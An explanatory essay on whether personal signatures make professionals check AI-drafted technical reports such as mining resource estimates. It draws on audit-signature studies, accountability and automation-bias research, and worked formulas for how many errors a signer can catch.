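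None of these cases involves a signed engineering or geological report, so they cannot show how often an AI error gets past a Qualified Person. But the signers missed errors that would have taken very little work to find, and many errors in a technical report take a lot of work to find.

| Error | In a legal or policy document | In a technical report | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A made-up court case | A laboratory report that nobody wrote | Search for it |
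| The source exists but does not support the claim | Carney's article on welfare | Density tests on fresh rock, applied to weathered rock | Read it |
| The sources are sound but the conclusion is wrong | An argument that harms the client's case | Two short veins drawn as one long one | Drill more holes, or mine the deposit |

If looking up a case takes two minutes, someone could have looked up all 45 citations in Al-Haroun's claim in an hour and a half. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that make this easier. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or about 11 hours in all.

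The invented gold deposit has 32 drill holes in an eight-by-four grid, with 52 pairs of neighbouring holes. For each pair, the model has to show whether the quartz continues from one hole to the next. The most direct test is to drill a new hole halfway between them. At $200 a metre, a 150-metre hole would cost $30,000, and testing all 52 pairs would cost about $1.6 million. No signer would do that for one report. At Phoenix, the error in the signed model emerged only after the company had started mining.

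A technical report also has no opposing party to check it. Haringey's solicitor had a reason to look up the cases and could do so from his desk, whereas an investor who doubts a reported vein cannot drill on the company's land to test it.

Invented citations reveal that a signer did not check the sources. Anyone who had tried to open the invented cases in *Mata* would have found that they did not exist. As models invent fewer sources, this clue will become rarer, even if signers check no more than before. A recent Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, suggests that false accounts of real sources may take the place of invented ones. A lawyer had used AI to revise a brief, and his opponents pointed out that it contained false quotations from real cases. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions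 of what the cases had decided. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. Brinsa reports that the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself, but only after his opponents had read the cases and objected a second time.

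## Whether a personal signature makes people check better

Many lawyers have signed AI-assisted filings without checking the citations, but they might have checked even less if nobody had to sign. To find out whether signing helps, researchers need to compare people who sign with similar people who don't. Canada's mining rule doesn't allow that comparison because it applied everywhere at once. Company audits are more useful, since several countries began naming the responsible auditor on known dates. Psychologists have also run hundreds of experiments on people who expect to answer for their decisions.

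### British audit partners start signing

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. A team does the work under an engagement partner, who is responsible for it. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act required this partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts. A common sign is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates rather than cash and that its circumstances don't explain. Suppose a company counts $10 million of unpaid invoices as income when it should expect customers to default on $1 million. Its profit is $1 million too high, and a strict auditor would object. Large abnormal accruals therefore suggest a lenient auditor, though they can also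 come from an unusual year.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the signature requirement. In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell and companies were less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which managers often reach by adjusting their estimates. Auditors also more often issued qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and other European countries generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved. In one comparison, with 2,104 observations, the effect on accruals was large, at −0.041, or about 4 per cent of a company's assets on the usual scale.

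Audit fees rose too, but that doesn't prove that checking improved. Partners may have done more work, or they may have charged more for the personal risk.

### American partners are named on a separate form

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggested a similar signature in 2009. It argued that signing would make partners feel more accountable and show investors who had led the audit. The large accounting firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect, and that personal liability would make them order unnecessary work. After six years of argument, the board compromised. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, the firm names the partner on a separate form, filed with the board within 35 days of the report first appearing in a securities filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

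Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year of the partner identification rule. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed that year.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, dealt with this by subtracting the change at companies that the rule should not have affected:

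effect of the rule = (after − before, newly named partners) − (after − before, control group)

Suppose abnormal accruals fall from 6.0 to 5.0 per cent of assets at companies with newly named partners, and from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent in the control group. A before-and-after study would show an improvement of 1.0 percentage point, but the control group improved by 0.9, so the rule accounts for only 0.1.

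The researchers used three control groups: large companies that had already named their partner in published material from their annual meetings, companies with audit reports dated just before the rule took effect, and British companies. The samples of companies with newly named partners contained 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, before the researchers narrowed some samples to match a control group.

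The before-and-after comparison again showed lower accruals and higher fees. With the main control groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Nine independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁹), so a single positive result is weak evidence. This result appeared against both control groups, though, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other two groups.

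The 95 per cent confidence interval for accruals, measured against the companies that had already named their partners, ran from −0.019 to 0.014. The study may therefore have missed a modest improvement, but the interval excludes one even half as large as the British −0.041. Accruals did fall at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, so the rule may have made partners more careful where a mistake was most likely to hurt them. The study covered only the first year, so it could not count accounts that companies later had to correct, because such errors typically take two or three years to emerge.

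### Why the British and American results differ

Chan Li co-wrote both the British study and the larger American one, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain why their results differ. They may differ because British partners sign the report, while American partners are named on a form that few investors read. Or American partners may already have been under so much pressure from lawsuits and inspections that naming them added little. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

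Evidence from the Netherlands counts against both. Dutch audit partners also had to start signing their reports, in a legal environment closer to Britain's than to America's, but *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality.

The British improvement is disputed. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and found that abnormal accruals rose after the British rule took effect. It concluded that the signature let companies look more accountable while continuing to manipulate their earnings.

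| Study | What changed | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | British partners signed | US and other European companies | Better audits, higher fees |
| *The facade of accountability* | British partners signed | Four markets with earlier signatures | More earnings manipulation |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch partners signed | British companies | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues | US firms named partners on a form | The previous year | Better audits, higher fees |
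| Cunningham and colleagues | US firms named partners on a form | Three control groups | Little consistent change |

The British rule took effect during a financial crisis, when managers and auditors had many other reasons to change their behaviour. The crisis hit some countries harder than others, so the result depends heavily on which countries researchers compare with Britain. The British signature may have improved audits, but the estimated effect of −0.041 is uncertain because two other studies of European signatures found no effect or the opposite effect. American investors seem to have paid little attention to the names at first. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), studies from soon after the American rule took effect found no significant market reactions when the forms came out.

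Mining signers differ from audit partners in ways that could make their signatures matter more. They have no equivalent of the American inspectors, and many work alone or in small consultancies, so they may have more room to improve. The audit rules also changed little, because the partner was already in charge and the rules only made the name public. A mining code makes somebody responsible in the first place, and the audit studies can't measure that effect.

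### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists can test accountability more directly by telling some people that they will have to justify their decisions and others that they won't. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how they reached the decision.

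Without these conditions, people tend to agree with the audience if they know its views, or look for arguments to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Both are easier than self-critical thinking, which Tetlock told Beck (2017) most forms of accountability don't produce.

A mining signer meets the conditions only in part.

| Condition | Does a mining signer meet it? |
|---|---|
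| Knows about the accountability before forming an opinion | Yes when directing the work, less clearly when a finished draft arrives |
| Doesn't know what the audience wants | Rarely, because the company usually wants a high estimate |
| Audience cares about accuracy | Regulators and most investors do, but the client may care more about the share price |
| Audience asks how the signer decided | Only in the few cases that a regulator or professional body examines |
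| Audience is well informed | Regulators' geologists are, most investors are not |

The largest problem is probably that the signer answers to the client. *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A geologist who answers mainly to the company's managers could react in the same way, without lying, by choosing the more generous of two defensible interpretations of a vein.

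Accountability may have improved how professional regulators judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information, in an experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University. The results favoured accountable regulators on decision time and accurate recall, and those regulators did not give undue weight to what they had read last. These results concern how people work, which a signature must change if it is to make them check. They don't show that accountable regulators reached the right answer more often.

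Research on accountability is extensive, but the results are mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which accountability made people estimate probabilities better and take contrary evidence more seriously. In others it made people defend bad investments, pay attention to irrelevant details or fall for "superficially plausible but specious reasoning". That last effect is a particular worry when the signer is reading a language model's draft, because the draft will be fluent and will usually contain a plausible reason for everything.

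### Answering for the method or the result

An organisation can judge people by how they worked or by whether they were right. Tetlock and Mellers call these process and outcome accountability, and discuss how they apply to intelligence analysts. Like resource estimators, these analysts make forecasts that may take years to test, and even a good analyst can be wrong through bad luck.

People held accountable for outcomes learn to manipulate the measure, even though the principle is hard to argue with. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company. A signer judged on how the mine performs might likewise estimate so cautiously that investors never hear about a good deposit.

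Process accountability avoids punishing bad luck, but it can turn into a ritual. The mining codes rely on it heavily, and the shared phrases that Mining Monthly noticed in companies' JORC checklists look like an early sign of this. Asking people to justify their method does not always help, even when they take it seriously. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen state their finding in the title of their paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

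For a technical report, process accountability would work best if signers knew in advance that they would face questions they couldn't answer without having checked. A signer could answer "Did you verify the data?" without checking anything, so a better question would be "Which 100 assays did you compare with the laboratory's certificates, and what did you find?"

### The signature at the top of the form

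In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. Signing first supposedly reminded them of their morals in time to affect what they wrote. The idea was once popular with governments.

The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies. In the laboratory, people claimed money for puzzles they said they had solved, and the researchers knew how many they had actually solved. Signing first rather than last reduced overclaiming by 1.05 standard deviations in the larger experiment and 0.53 in the smaller one, which are large effects for such a small change to a form.

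The 2012 results did not hold up in larger tests. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants. The last directly repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original sample. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations, and found none. The five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote this one, and said in it that they now questioned their earlier results.

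They also published the data from the insurance experiment. In 2021 the research-methods blog Data Colada examined the data and showed that someone had fabricated it. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, so as many people had apparently driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. Customers had supposedly reported their mileage by hand, but hardly anyone seemed to have rounded a number. Half the starting mileages were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

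The retraction has limited bearing on mining signatures because the experiments were designed to test where people should sign, not whether they should sign. Two of them, one from each paper, also included people who signed nothing, and neither found a difference between those people and the ones who signed at the bottom, where a Competent Person signs. Kristal and colleagues considered this too little evidence for a conclusion.

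A declaration's content may matter more than its position. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took none. Ten oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests, so at least some of the oaths worked, though experts were poor at predicting which ones would.

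But these experiments are about lying, and most bad technical reports are not lies. Players of the tax game knew their true income, while John Archibald apparently did not know that the estimate he signed was unreliable. An oath to be honest would probably have made no difference to him.

### People who trust an automated aid

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is closer to the problem with model-drafted reports. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine's advice even though better evidence contradicts it.

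In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

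These students had been warned about the machine, and they thought it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent. They still failed to look at a gauge on the same screen. Telling signers that language models make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A company could reasonably adopt an aid like this and accept the new kind of error. Doing so is riskier in a resource estimate, because one wrongly drawn vein can do more harm than a hundred corrected typing errors would have done.

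In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would help by telling participants in a similar task that they would have to justify different aspects of their performance. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same effect. A signer who mainly has to answer for meeting a filing deadline may therefore take care to meet it without checking the report any better.

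The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already know that they could die in a real crash, so a researcher's questions may add little to the accountability they feel. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked at the data afterwards. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots check more, but it is equally possible that careful pilots both check more and say they feel accountable.

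These results are about people using older aids, which issued short instructions that could be tested with a glance at a gauge. A language model gives reasons along with its answer, and testing its choice of vein may take days or a new drill hole. Accountability can make someone more willing to check, but it can't provide the means to check. It should therefore help most with errors that are easy to find.

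### What it would take to test signers

The evidence is strongest for accountability that starts before the work, makes a person answer for accuracy, and involves an informed questioner with no preferred answer. It is much weaker for merely publishing a name. One study of signatures on British audits found better audits, while another found more earnings manipulation. The Dutch study found no substantial change, and the American studies had conflicting results.

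None of these studies measures how many more errors a signer finds because of the signature, which is the number an investor would want. The audit studies come closest to technical reports because they cover experts who sign long, complicated documents. But they infer the quality of the checking from the company's accounts, and nobody knows how many errors the partners missed. The laboratory experiments count errors exactly, but mostly in tasks that last minutes, and none had experts sign a long technical report.

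An experiment could do this by planting errors in model-drafted reports and giving them to qualified geologists. One group would review the reports anonymously, another would sign them, and a third would sign them knowing that an independent expert would later ask how they had checked them. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of signing from the effect of expecting questions.

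The experiment would need a lot of geologists. Suppose anonymous reviewers find 50 per cent of the planted errors and signers find 60 per cent. With one error per report, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference requires this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Three groups would need about 1,150 geologists, far more than the 654 people who signed JORC reports in 2021. Planting ten errors in each report would reduce that number, but not tenfold, because a careful geologist tends to find more of them than a careless one. If the correlation between one person's results on any two errors is 0.2, each group needs about 108 people, or 324 in all. At an assumed $1,500 a day for three days each, their time would cost about $1.5 million, less than an eightieth of what Rubicon raised for the mine at Phoenix.

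## How much one signer can check when models draft the analysis

Until somebody runs that experiment, anyone who wants to know how many errors a signer would find in a model-drafted report has to calculate it from assumptions. Five quantities are enough for a rough answer:

- N, the number of claims in the report that somebody could check, such as a copied assay, a density or the category of a block
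- e, the share of those claims that are wrong
- T, the time the signer has
- t, the time one check takes
- d, the chance that a check catches the error if the claim is wrong

If the signer picks claims at random and corrects every error they find, then:

share of claims checked: c = min(1, T / (N t))

expected errors left = N e (1 − c d)

Suppose a report contains 2,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong. The signer has 40 hours, needs six minutes to check each claim and catches nine in ten of the errors in the claims checked. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a technical report. The draft contains 40 errors. The signer can check 400 claims, a fifth of the total, and so finds about 7 errors and leaves about 33.

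| Signer's workload | Checks per report | Errors left in each report, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One report in 200 hours | 2,000 | 4 |
| One report in 40 hours | 400 | 33 |
| Three reports in 40 hours | 133 | 38 |
| No checking | 0 | 40 |

The signer with three reports leaves only about five more errors in each report than the signer with one does. Both have checked a small part of what they sign, so neither signature is good evidence that the report is correct.

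Geologists who build an estimate by hand over several months check much of it as they go, because they notice when a number looks odd. If an AI model writes the draft, the signer's 40 hours may be the only time any person spends on most of its claims.

### What a clean sample is worth

Random checks are better for judging a draft than for repairing it. The chance that k checks find at least one error is:

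1 − (1 − e d)ᵏ

A signer who checks 400 claims has about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a draft that contains 40. If the signer catches nine in ten of the errors among the claims checked, finding seven implies that 1.9 per cent of all claims are wrong, or about 39. The signer should then send the draft back, because correcting only those seven before signing would leave more than 30 others.

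A single decisive error is much harder to find. If the only mistake that matters is one wrongly drawn vein, the signer's chance of finding it is c × d, or 18 per cent. That estimate is generous, since few people could judge a vein in six minutes.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study the same problem from the reader's side by asking how likely a document is to be reliable once it has passed a partial check. They assembled documents from claims that fact-checking researchers had already labelled, put two false claims in each unreliable one, and checked five claims per document at random. Unreliable documents passed 22 per cent of the time when they had 10 claims and 88 per cent when they had 80. A reader who began with even odds that a document was reliable could be 82 per cent confident in a 10-claim document that passed, but only 53 per cent confident in an 80-claim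 one. For the reader to be 80 per cent confident, a checker would have to examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

Their calculation assumes that every check is perfect. Suppose instead that d is 0.9, and that the 2,000-claim report is equally likely to contain no errors or two. If the signer spends a week checking 400 claims and finds no errors, the chance that the report contains none rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82²), or 60 per cent.

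An AI model can add pages of correct but trivial claims to a report with almost no extra work, and each added claim makes a random check less likely to land on the one that is wrong.

### Faults in the source data

A check usually means comparing a claim with its source. If the source itself is wrong, the two agree and d is zero. When s is the share of errors that come from the source data:

expected errors left = N e [s + (1 − s)(1 − c d)]

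If 10 of the 40 errors are in the source data, where the signer's checks can't catch them, 400 checks leave about 35 errors. Checking every claim would take 200 hours and still leave 13, compared with 4 under the simpler formula. If samples were salted, as at Busang, all the grades would be false but would still match the database.

AI makes this worse if the same database feeds the draft, its tables and the software that checks them. *SARC-DQ* (2026), a paper on data quality in AI agents, cites research in which strong reasoning models made confident errors after their tools returned corrupted information. A signer therefore can't judge the quality of the data from the tone of the draft.

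Some source errors are easier to catch because they affect many claims. If one wrong density makes 40 claims wrong, a signer who finds any of the 40 can trace the cause and correct the rest. This works only if the signer checks the density against rock or laboratory records rather than the database.

### When the model gets better

Better models reduce e, but they may also lead people to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much a sensible worker would check. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with the consequences if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are faulty. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate responds to a better model by checking less, which saves time but leaves the same share of finished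 drafts faulty. Better models reduce that share only once they are good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo also tested what happens when the checker trusts the model too much. An AI reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. The reviewer was a model working to stated costs, so the result isn't direct evidence about geologists. However, Skitka's students also stopped looking at their gauges when they had a mostly reliable aid.

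If the model has improved, checking less does little harm on average. Suppose e falls tenfold to 0.2 per cent, so that the draft contains four errors. A signer who makes 400 checks leaves an average of 3.3 errors, and one who makes only 40 leaves 3.9. Checking less is still risky because the signer may be wrong about the improvement, or the four remaining errors may be the serious ones. A clean sample also becomes less informative, because a signer who makes 400 checks on a draft with four errors finds none of them almost half the time.

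In Lijo's example, a model would have to produce 352 consecutive faultless drafts, all of them audited, for anyone to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it no longer needs checking. Australia's signers averaged 4.6 reports each in 2021, so one signer would need 77 years to audit that many. The vendor would replace the model long before then.

### When the model is better than the signer

The formula assumes that the signer recognises a correct claim. Recent results in physics suggest that this assumption can fail. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers, from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own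 solutions.

Errors like these are common in tests that experts write. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 98 rejected questions from one test. The audit attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In another test, reviewers found errors in 30 of 50 questions.

To include this in the formula, let a be the chance that the signer wrongly "corrects" a claim that was right. The 400 checks cover about 8 wrong claims and 392 right ones. If a is 5 per cent, the signer fixes 7 errors and introduces 20. Checking improves the report only if:

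a < e d / (1 − e)

If 2 per cent of the model's claims are wrong, the signer can spoil about one correct claim in 54 before their changes add more errors than they remove. If 0.2 per cent are wrong, the limit is about one in 550. The better the model, the riskier it is for the signer to overrule it on their own judgement. When they disagree with it, they should instead have the claim checked by another method or person, as the physicists did when they went back to their specialists.

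A signer in geology has less to check against than these tests provide, because the most important geological judgements have no known correct answers. Chandra and colleagues chose problems where someone had already turned a scientific question into a calculation, and they found current agents poor at choosing which questions to ask.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the wider difficulty a cognitive gap between the effort needed to understand and check an AI contribution and a researcher's expertise, attention and capacity. Chandra and colleagues think no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. A metallurgist who signs for a whole model-drafted report would face a similar gap when checking the geology.

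The mistakes that agents did make suggest that a signer who could not have done a calculation can often still check whether its inputs belong to the deposit. Two weaker agents applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. Another used starting data from a published paper although the problem specified different data. Applying the density of fresh rock to weathered rock is the same kind of error.

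### Will signers have more time?

If AI saves time on drafting, signers could spend that time on checks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and mostly put the time back into research. As some stages became easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones, such as physical experiments and validation. The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

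Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's finding that 89 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output. For 46 per cent, checking takes more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking has time for 17 six-minute checks. The survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users, and it didn't measure how many errors the checks found.

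Consultancies will be tempted to take on more reports. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts, in which every minute spent on one draft delays those behind it. The longer the queue, the riskier a draft has to look before the reviewer checks it. Somebody else then has to check whatever the signer doesn't. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes this happening in science, where authors' unchecked AI work passes to peer reviewers who cannot realistically reconstruct it. Investors are worse placed than peer reviewers because they can't ask for the data.

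### Nine remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted checking | Raises c for the claims that matter most | Lowers c for the rest |
| Automated checks by independent tools | Raises c to nearly 1 for some kinds of error | False alarms |
| Machine-checkable calculations | Reduces t and raises d for arithmetic | Preparing data and code that others can run |
| Several signers, each with their own items | Raises T, and d where each knows the subject | More fees, and gaps between sections |
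| Filed record of checks | Lets outsiders see c | Signer's time |
| Independent resampling | Raises d above zero for faults in the source data | Travel, assays, sometimes drilling |
| Random re-review | Discourages signers from letting c fall | Reviewers' time |
| Caps on reports per signer | Protects T | Higher fees |
| Duties on firms and model suppliers | Reduces e and protects T | Audits, higher prices |

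**Risk-weighted checking.** Most of the 2,000 claims hardly affect the estimated ounces. Suppose the signer lists the 100 that affect them most, checks all of those, and picks the other 300 to check at random. The chance of catching the decisive error rises from 18 to 90 per cent if it is on the list, and falls to 14 per cent if it isn't. A signer whose list includes the decisive claim four times in five would catch the error 75 per cent of the time, with no extra hours.

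A signer can also check the most doubtful claims first. *BatteryLake* (2026) describes a system for curating battery data that accepts an AI model's confident decisions and sends the rest to a person. If the reviewer is always right, the remaining error rate is the share of decisions accepted automatically multiplied by the error rate among them. For the gold report, suppose the model is confident about 1,600 claims, of which 0.5 per cent are wrong, and the signer checks the other 400. About 11 errors remain, 8 in the unchecked claims and about 3 that the signer misses, compared with 33 after random checks. The gain disappears if the model is as confident about its wrong claims as its right ones, which may well happen when the source data are bad.

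**Automated checks by independent tools.** Some of the most useful checks are simple. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a faulty merge of three data files that produced a table 260 times too large without an error message. A rule that flagged fivefold growth caught the problem without using AI. A similar rule with a lower threshold could alert a signer that 320 samples had become 640.

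More elaborate systems reduce silent errors, which are plausible wrong answers delivered without a warning, but many remain. *Fail Loudly* (2026) added explicit checks to AI data analysis and reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 in 1,054 tasks, which is still more than a quarter of the tasks.

Using a second AI model as the checker raises the problem of shared blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

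p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p is the share of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10 per cent and their errors are unrelated, both accept 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, which the researchers found for pairs from the same model family using one way of reading the models' internal activity, both accept 4.2 per cent. With 0.26, the figure for different families, both accept 3.3 per cent. In practice, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent within families to 8.9 per cent across them, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the models. A company should therefore care more about how accurate the second model is than about who made it.

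The drafting model still shouldn't check its own draft. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. A fresh session of the drafting model plus a different model found only 56.7 per cent of them, and two fresh sessions of the drafting model found 42.7 per cent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability rather than from mixing models. The study was small, and vendors have since replaced the models it used.

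A more promising design separates finding errors from judging them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one AI component search a mathematical solution piece by piece and propose specific errors, while another decided whether each was real and serious. This left people with 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions to review than asking a model for repeated verdicts on the whole solution, with the same limit on how many valid ones were rejected. The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tested. A signer could check a specific objection, such as "the density on page 40 comes from fresh rock", more quickly than a warning that the report may be unreliable.

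**Machine-checkable calculations.** If the company supplies the assays, the code and every setting in runnable form, the signer can reproduce the total in minutes and test how different weights change it. Reading the model's explanation is no substitute, because the explanation may not match what the code did. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rationale that describes certain accounts as excluded when the query included them. In a gold report, the text might describe a cap on high assays that the code never applied. Rerunning the calculation shows only that the total follows from the inputs. Hall notes that formal rules can settle a mathematical proof, while a predicted protein function needs a laboratory test. Similarly, a predicted vein has to be tested by drilling.

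Three signers with 40 hours each can make 1,200 checks. If they divide the claims, about 18 errors remain. If all three check the same 400 claims, 32 remain, because they catch nearly every error in a fifth of the report but leave the other four fifths unchecked. Dividing the work also lets each signer check the claims they understand. One of them should also check figures, such as densities, that pass from one section to another.

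A filed record of checks would list the claims each signer checked, the method and the errors found. Anyone could then see that a signer had checked 400 of 2,000 claims. If writing up the record adds a minute to each check, the signer completes 343 checks instead of 400 in the same time and leaves one more error. That loss is small compared with the benefit of making it hard to sign without checking. The experiments on accountability also suggest that people work more carefully when they expect questions about their method. *Managing Verification Debt* recommends that authors also show reviewers which conclusions depend on which steps, and which steps remain unverified.

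To find faults in the source data, the signer needs new, independent evidence, such as certificates straight from the laboratory or fresh pieces of core. The signer has to ask for the core before the company crushes it, which may be long before the draft exists.

**Random re-review.** A professional body could pick reports at random and ask signers for the working behind some of their recorded checks. If a signer had invented a tenth of the checks, asking for the working behind 20 of them would expose at least one invention 88 per cent of the time. Yehl counted 546 Canadian reports for 2024. Reviewing one in 20 of them, for 40 hours each, would take about 1,100 hours, less than one person's working year. The reviewer should not know the first verdict, as in the regulators' own repeat scoring.

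Re-review is less useful for measuring d. Only about one in 500 of the claims a signer has checked and passed would be wrong, so the body would have to combine results from many reports.

**Caps on reports per signer.** American laboratories have long worked under a similar limit. After newspaper reports in 1987 about "Pap mills" that rushed through cervical smears, a federal law limited each screener to 100 slides a day. The limit is proportional to time, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each screener and review it every six months.

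Speed affects accuracy. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which screeners cut their time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and their false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a national committee on the subject, told Paxton that workload limits were a key reason screening had improved since 1988. She also said that the original numbers had no scientific basis and that laboratories could treat a limit as a quota. When machines that highlight suspicious areas arrived, the regulator let screeners using one such system examine 200 slides a day, although another pathologist said the effect on accuracy was still unknown. California has a lower limit of 80 slides, and in August 2026 New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed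 reducing its limit from 100 to 80.

Consultancies that adopt AI drafting will probably ask for the same kind of concession. A cap on the number of reports would work poorly in mining, because one report may cover three drill holes and another a whole mine. A minimum number of hours for each type of report would be closer to the rule for slides, and would stop a signer from fitting three resource estimates into a 40-hour week.

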